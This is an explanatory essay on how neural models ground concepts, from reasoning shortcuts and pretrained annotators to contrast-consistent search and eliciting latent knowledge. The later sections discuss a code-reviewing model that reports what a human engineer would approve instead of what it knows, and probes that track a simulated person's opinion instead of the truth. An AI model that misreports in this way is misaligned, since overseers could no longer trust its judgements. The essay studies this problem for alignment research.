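A neuro-symbolic predictor usually learns its concepts from scratch, using only labels and rules. Foundation models are large networks already trained on huge collections of text and images, and many can answer "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" without further training. A developer can therefore take the concepts from such a model and use the rules only for reasoning.

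### What captions add

Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act as both concept supervision and multi-task learning. Many image models learn by matching pictures to captions. A caption such as "a woman crossing at a green light" is a rough concept annotation, and each new caption is a slightly different task that uses the same concepts. To match a huge number of captions, a model probably has to represent elementary properties such as colour and shape separately.

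In the driving task, "stop" and "go" labels never distinguish pedestrians from red lights, but captions do, because people use "pedestrian" and "red light" for different pictures. A model that mistook every pedestrian for a red light would match many pictures to the wrong text. Captions are still a broad but incomplete form of supervision, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. A picture may contain a traffic light even if its caption doesn't mention one.

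### Trained and prompted concepts

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of supplying concepts to a fixed program. In the first, the neuro-symbolic systems Scallop and ISED trained a network through the program, using only the final answers as labels. In the second, a pretrained model was prompted for the concepts, and the program ran on its output. These models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and open models of several sizes, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 VL. The table shows how far the best trained system was ahead of the best prompted one.

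| Task | Lead of training over prompting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 11 |
| Value of a handwritten formula | 25 |
| Plant species from a photograph of a leaf | 31 |
| Questions about rendered objects | −15 |
| Family relations described in a text | −39 |

Training has its largest lead on leaves, where the program is a decision tree that identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Stein and colleagues examined the leaves that Scallop classified correctly and Gemini did not. Human judges found Scallop's concepts right in only 16% of these cases. In one example, Scallop's network classified the edge as finely serrated, while Gemini classified it as smooth. A finely serrated edge leads to the right species, but the edge is barely visible in the photograph. The judges agreed so little about texture that people probably can't determine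 it from these pictures.

The same comparison gave 14% for the rendered objects and 0% for the family relations. These percentages cover only the cases where training succeeded and prompting failed, so they don't show how often the trained networks' concepts are wrong overall.

Stein and colleagues call the fault symbol hallucination, meaning that the network outputs concepts that don't appear in the input but lead the program to the right answer. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and also cases where the program itself is faulty, so that only wrong concepts can produce the right answer. For one of the family stories, the program could not derive the answer from the correct facts, but it got the right answer when Scallop's network output the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son.

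This study found symbol hallucination in the networks trained with Scallop, though Marconato and colleagues cite it as evidence of the problem in prompted language models. A prompted model gets no feedback from the program, so ambiguous rules can't change what its concepts mean. It still makes mistakes, as Gemini did with the leaves, but many of them lead to wrong answers that a developer can see. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on final answers would restore that feedback. Stein and colleagues accept this risk but expect a capable starting model to limit the damage.

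### Pretrained models as annotators

A developer can also use a pretrained model to annotate training images and train a smaller model on the annotations. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with three annotators. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO locates objects a phrase describes, and LLaVA-Phi3 answers questions about an image.

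The quality of the annotations depended heavily on the pictures. On CUB, a set of bird photographs with 112 concepts such as bill shape, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall against the reference annotations. On Shapes3d, a set of simple computer-generated objects, its precision was 18%, and even CLIP, the best annotator there, had only about 30% precision and recall. The models' training data surely included colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the pictures caused the low scores.

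They then trained concept bottleneck models on each set of annotations to predict whether a picture contains a red pill (Shapes3d), a celebrity's recorded gender (CelebA) or a bird's species (CUB). All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Source of concept annotations | Label F1 | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Reference annotations | 99 | 99 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 96 | 31 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 52 | 24 |
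| Shapes3d | LLaVA-Phi3 | 54 | 17 |
| CelebA | Reference annotations | 95 | 75 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 99 | 41 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 98 | 32 |
| CelebA | LLaVA-Phi3 | 95 | 51 |
| CUB | Reference annotations | 69 | 91 |
| CUB | CLIP | 68 | 25 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 60 | 79 |
| CUB | LLaVA-Phi3 | 66 | 43 |

The concept score is the average area under the ROC curve, for which guessing normally gives 50%. Scores far below 50% would mean the models got the concepts systematically backwards, which seems unlikely for so many of them. The column is therefore safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

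With CLIP's annotations, the model finds red pills almost as well as the reference model does, although its concepts are far worse. Debole and colleagues attribute part of this to leakage, in which a concept's numerical score carries information unrelated to the concept. They trained a separate classifier on the concepts that should be least useful for predicting the label. For the CLIP-based model on Shapes3d, this classifier predicted the label much better than the true values of those concepts allowed.

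This fault resembles a joint reasoning shortcut, since the model learns its final layer along with its use of the concepts. But it has a different origin, because the annotator supplied poor concepts to begin with. The three annotators are small or old by current standards. Debole and colleagues chose models that developers actually use for annotation, and note that larger ones might annotate better at a higher cost.

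### Stating a rule and applying it

A Bongard problem shows six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the rule that separates them, such as "triangles" against "quadrilaterals". The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred of these puzzles. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) tested eight vision-language models on them. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25 each. The best of 20 human participants solved 68.

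In a second test, the models received the correct rule and had to decide which side of it each drawing was on. One puzzle separates spirals by the direction they turn, and Claude and GPT-4o called nearly all of them clockwise. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, classifying all twelve drawings correctly in 30 of the puzzles. In a third test, the models only had to list possible rules. Of the 44 puzzles that o1 solved in at least two of three attempts, it passed both other tests on 14.

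So o1 could often state the right rule without applying it correctly to every drawing. This criterion is strict, because a model that classified each drawing correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all twelve right in only 28% of the puzzles. Even so, a correct statement of the rule was weak evidence that the model could recognise what its words referred to.

Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models may infer a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it on each one. The models may also remember published solutions. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) checked for memorisation by swapping the two sides, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy stayed at about 84%. But they did this in the test that gives the model the rule, so the result doesn't show whether the model relies on memory when it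 has to find the rule itself.

Langenfeld and colleagues also tried to tie the stated rule to the decision. Their system has the model write a Python program for each candidate rule, adjusts the program's numerical thresholds, and runs it on the drawings. If no program fits well enough, the model classifies the drawings itself. This raised the number of solved puzzles from 44 to 51, compared with a human average of 47. Unlike a sentence, a program shows exactly how the system separates the drawings. It can still measure the wrong property, because many different measurements separate a dozen drawings.

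Newer models have better but still uneven vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on 85 questions that require looking repeatedly, such as following a rope through its crossings. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

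In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 visual questions that three annotators had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% right in at least one of three attempts. It scored 83.4% on fine distinctions between similar things but only 27.5% on counting, though that was the highest counting score of any model tested. Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures exaggerate how often the models fail on everyday pictures.

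*BabyVision* (2026) offers one explanation for such failures. People can compare two shapes directly, but the models seem to compress them into something like a verbal description, which loses small differences in curvature. If so, pretraining should give models good concepts for properties that people often name and worse ones for properties that captions rarely describe.

All these failures produce wrong answers, so ordinary testing can find them. It is harder to tell whether a model is right when nobody can check its answer.

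### Consistency in place of answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using logical consistency for this purpose. A language model may repeat a common misconception even if its internal activity distinguishes the true statement from the false one. The method, contrast-consistent search, looks for that distinction without using any correct answers. It assumes that truth obeys consistency rules that few other features in a language model are likely to obey.

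The method turns each question into two statements, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and the method records its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. It then subtracts the average activation for all "Yes" statements from each of them, does the same for "No", and rescales the results, so that the final word leaves less of a trace. A small classifier called a probe converts each statement's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No", training minimises

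[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

over all questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids the issue by giving both statements one half. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01, and with two outputs of 0.5 it is 0 + 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also minimize this loss. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal (1 if it does, 0 if not), and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though in this example it only reports whether the question mentions an animal.

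For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and each has a probe with zero loss. One pattern is the truth, and another is its exact opposite. The developer has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", which requires some known answers. The XOR task with a shared bit reader has the same ambiguity, because flipping every bit changes no label.

A developer could also require consistency for "and", "or" and "if", but many sets of false beliefs would still pass. Twenty logically independent statements can be called true or false in 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Each combination extends to all compound statements without contradiction, because the truth values of the parts determine that of the whole. Links between statements, such as "every mammal is an animal", rule out some combinations, but a coherent set of false beliefs can satisfy those links too.

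A second theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that, with a slight correction to the loss formula, any probe can be converted into a probe for any other feature without changing its loss. Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to represent most of these features, and training may be more likely to find the probe that tracks the truth.

### What the probes learned

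Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the probes learn in training. They used the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and two versions of the smaller T5. On one task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, the probes did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

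In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgements everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched, which would give the same results. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

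In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was less explicit. She classified example texts correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answers Alice would have given. Two standard methods that look for the main divisions in the data, without any consistency rule, mostly gave the correct topic.

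One of these standard methods, principal component analysis, otherwise made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the consistency rule has little effect on the predictions and that both methods pick up whatever difference is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes how averaging out "Yes" and "No" removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent one is not necessarily knowledge.

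Burns had suggested that if only a few features behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. They expect future methods that add more consistency rules to have the same difficulty.

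### Honest answers and simulated verdicts

Contrast-consistent search was one attempt at a broader problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. The aim is to train an AI to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't observe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the central difficulty as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

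In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct.

| Code | In the training data? | Honest model | Model that simulates the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | yes | correct | correct |
| Has an obvious bug | yes | incorrect | incorrect |
| Has a bug too subtle for the engineer | no | incorrect | correct |

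Every training label is right, and both models match all of them. They differ only on the code for which people most need help.

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's own beliefs. They prove that training may produce the simulator under three conditions: the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the evaluator would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any of the models that perform best on the training data over the others. The paper's title is stronger than this result, which rules out a guarantee of honesty for such methods but doesn't show that the simulator is likely. Real training methods do favour some models over others, though nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a guarantee for methods that examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

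A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, only the simulator gets the top score. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain subtle bugs and the engineer approves them all. An honest model then disagrees with 1% of the labels, so it can't get the top score. The faulty family-relations program had the same effect on Scallop's network.

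*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, from bad evaluators to good ones, so that it learns which level applies. In use, the model is asked to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This may encourage honest answers, but the training data contain no verdicts from an ideal evaluator. The model has to extrapolate from the verdicts of imperfect ones, and those verdicts alone don't determine how.

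### How far the parallel goes

In each of these cases, at least two interpretations pass every check that training applies.

| Case | What training checks | Intended meaning | Another meaning that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | "Stop" or "go" under the rule | "Red light" stands for red lights | "Red light" stands for pedestrians |
| Contrast-consistent search | Opposite answers to "Yes" and "No" | The statement is true | Alice would agree |
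| Code reviewer | The engineer's verdict | The code works | The engineer would approve it |

Some of these connections already appear in the literature. Stein and colleagues treat reasoning shortcuts as a consequence of learning concepts through a program. Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems to an earlier identifiability result, that a network apparently can't separate the underlying factors of its data without supervision. But none of these works applies the theory of reasoning shortcuts to contrast-consistent search or to eliciting latent knowledge. That step is an inference from the shared structure, and it has several weak points.

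Counting reasoning shortcuts requires a known rule that turns concepts into labels. A language model mostly learns to predict text, and its concepts and reasoning come from the same weights, so there is no separate inference layer whose ambiguities could be counted. The analysis of joint reasoning shortcuts allows for learned rules, but it still assumes that the model derives its labels from a separate list of concepts.

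The theory also assumes that people and the model share a list of concepts, since otherwise there is no intended map to compare with the learned one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the failure of this assumption ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside, but concede that it may be unclear what counts as an honest answer when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world. It would then be equally unclear what it means for the grounding to be wrong.

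Pretrained models also receive far more indirect supervision than a driving model with two labels. Every text that mentions red lights constrains what the words can mean, and adding a task can never add shortcuts. This is good reason to expect that a large model doesn't confuse pedestrians with red lights. However, the theorem about additional tasks assumes that the model uses the same concept map for every task. The Bongard results suggest that a model can use a word correctly in a rule and still misapply it to a drawing, so text may constrain how the model uses a word in rules without determining how it applies the word to images.

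Indirect supervision is also scarcest where people can't check the answers. People who write captions can see both pedestrians and red lights, so their captions distinguish the two. But text rarely distinguishes working code from broken code that looks correct to every reader, unless someone finds the bug later.

If the code reviewer simulates the engineer, it may accurately represent whether the code works but not report it. A better probe could then, in principle, recover the information. The merged driving model, by contrast, may have no separate representation of pedestrians for a probe to find, because its training never required one.

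Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that answering it will require extending the theory. Developers can still use consistency checks to find errors, because when a model contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is wrong. But passing these checks doesn't show which of several consistent interpretations the model has learned.

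To tell the interpretations apart, a developer needs cases where they give different answers and someone knows which answer is correct. For the code reviewer, the developer could plant bugs that an ordinary engineer would miss. A model that finds them is not simulating an ordinary engineer, though it might be simulating an engineer who knows where the bugs are.
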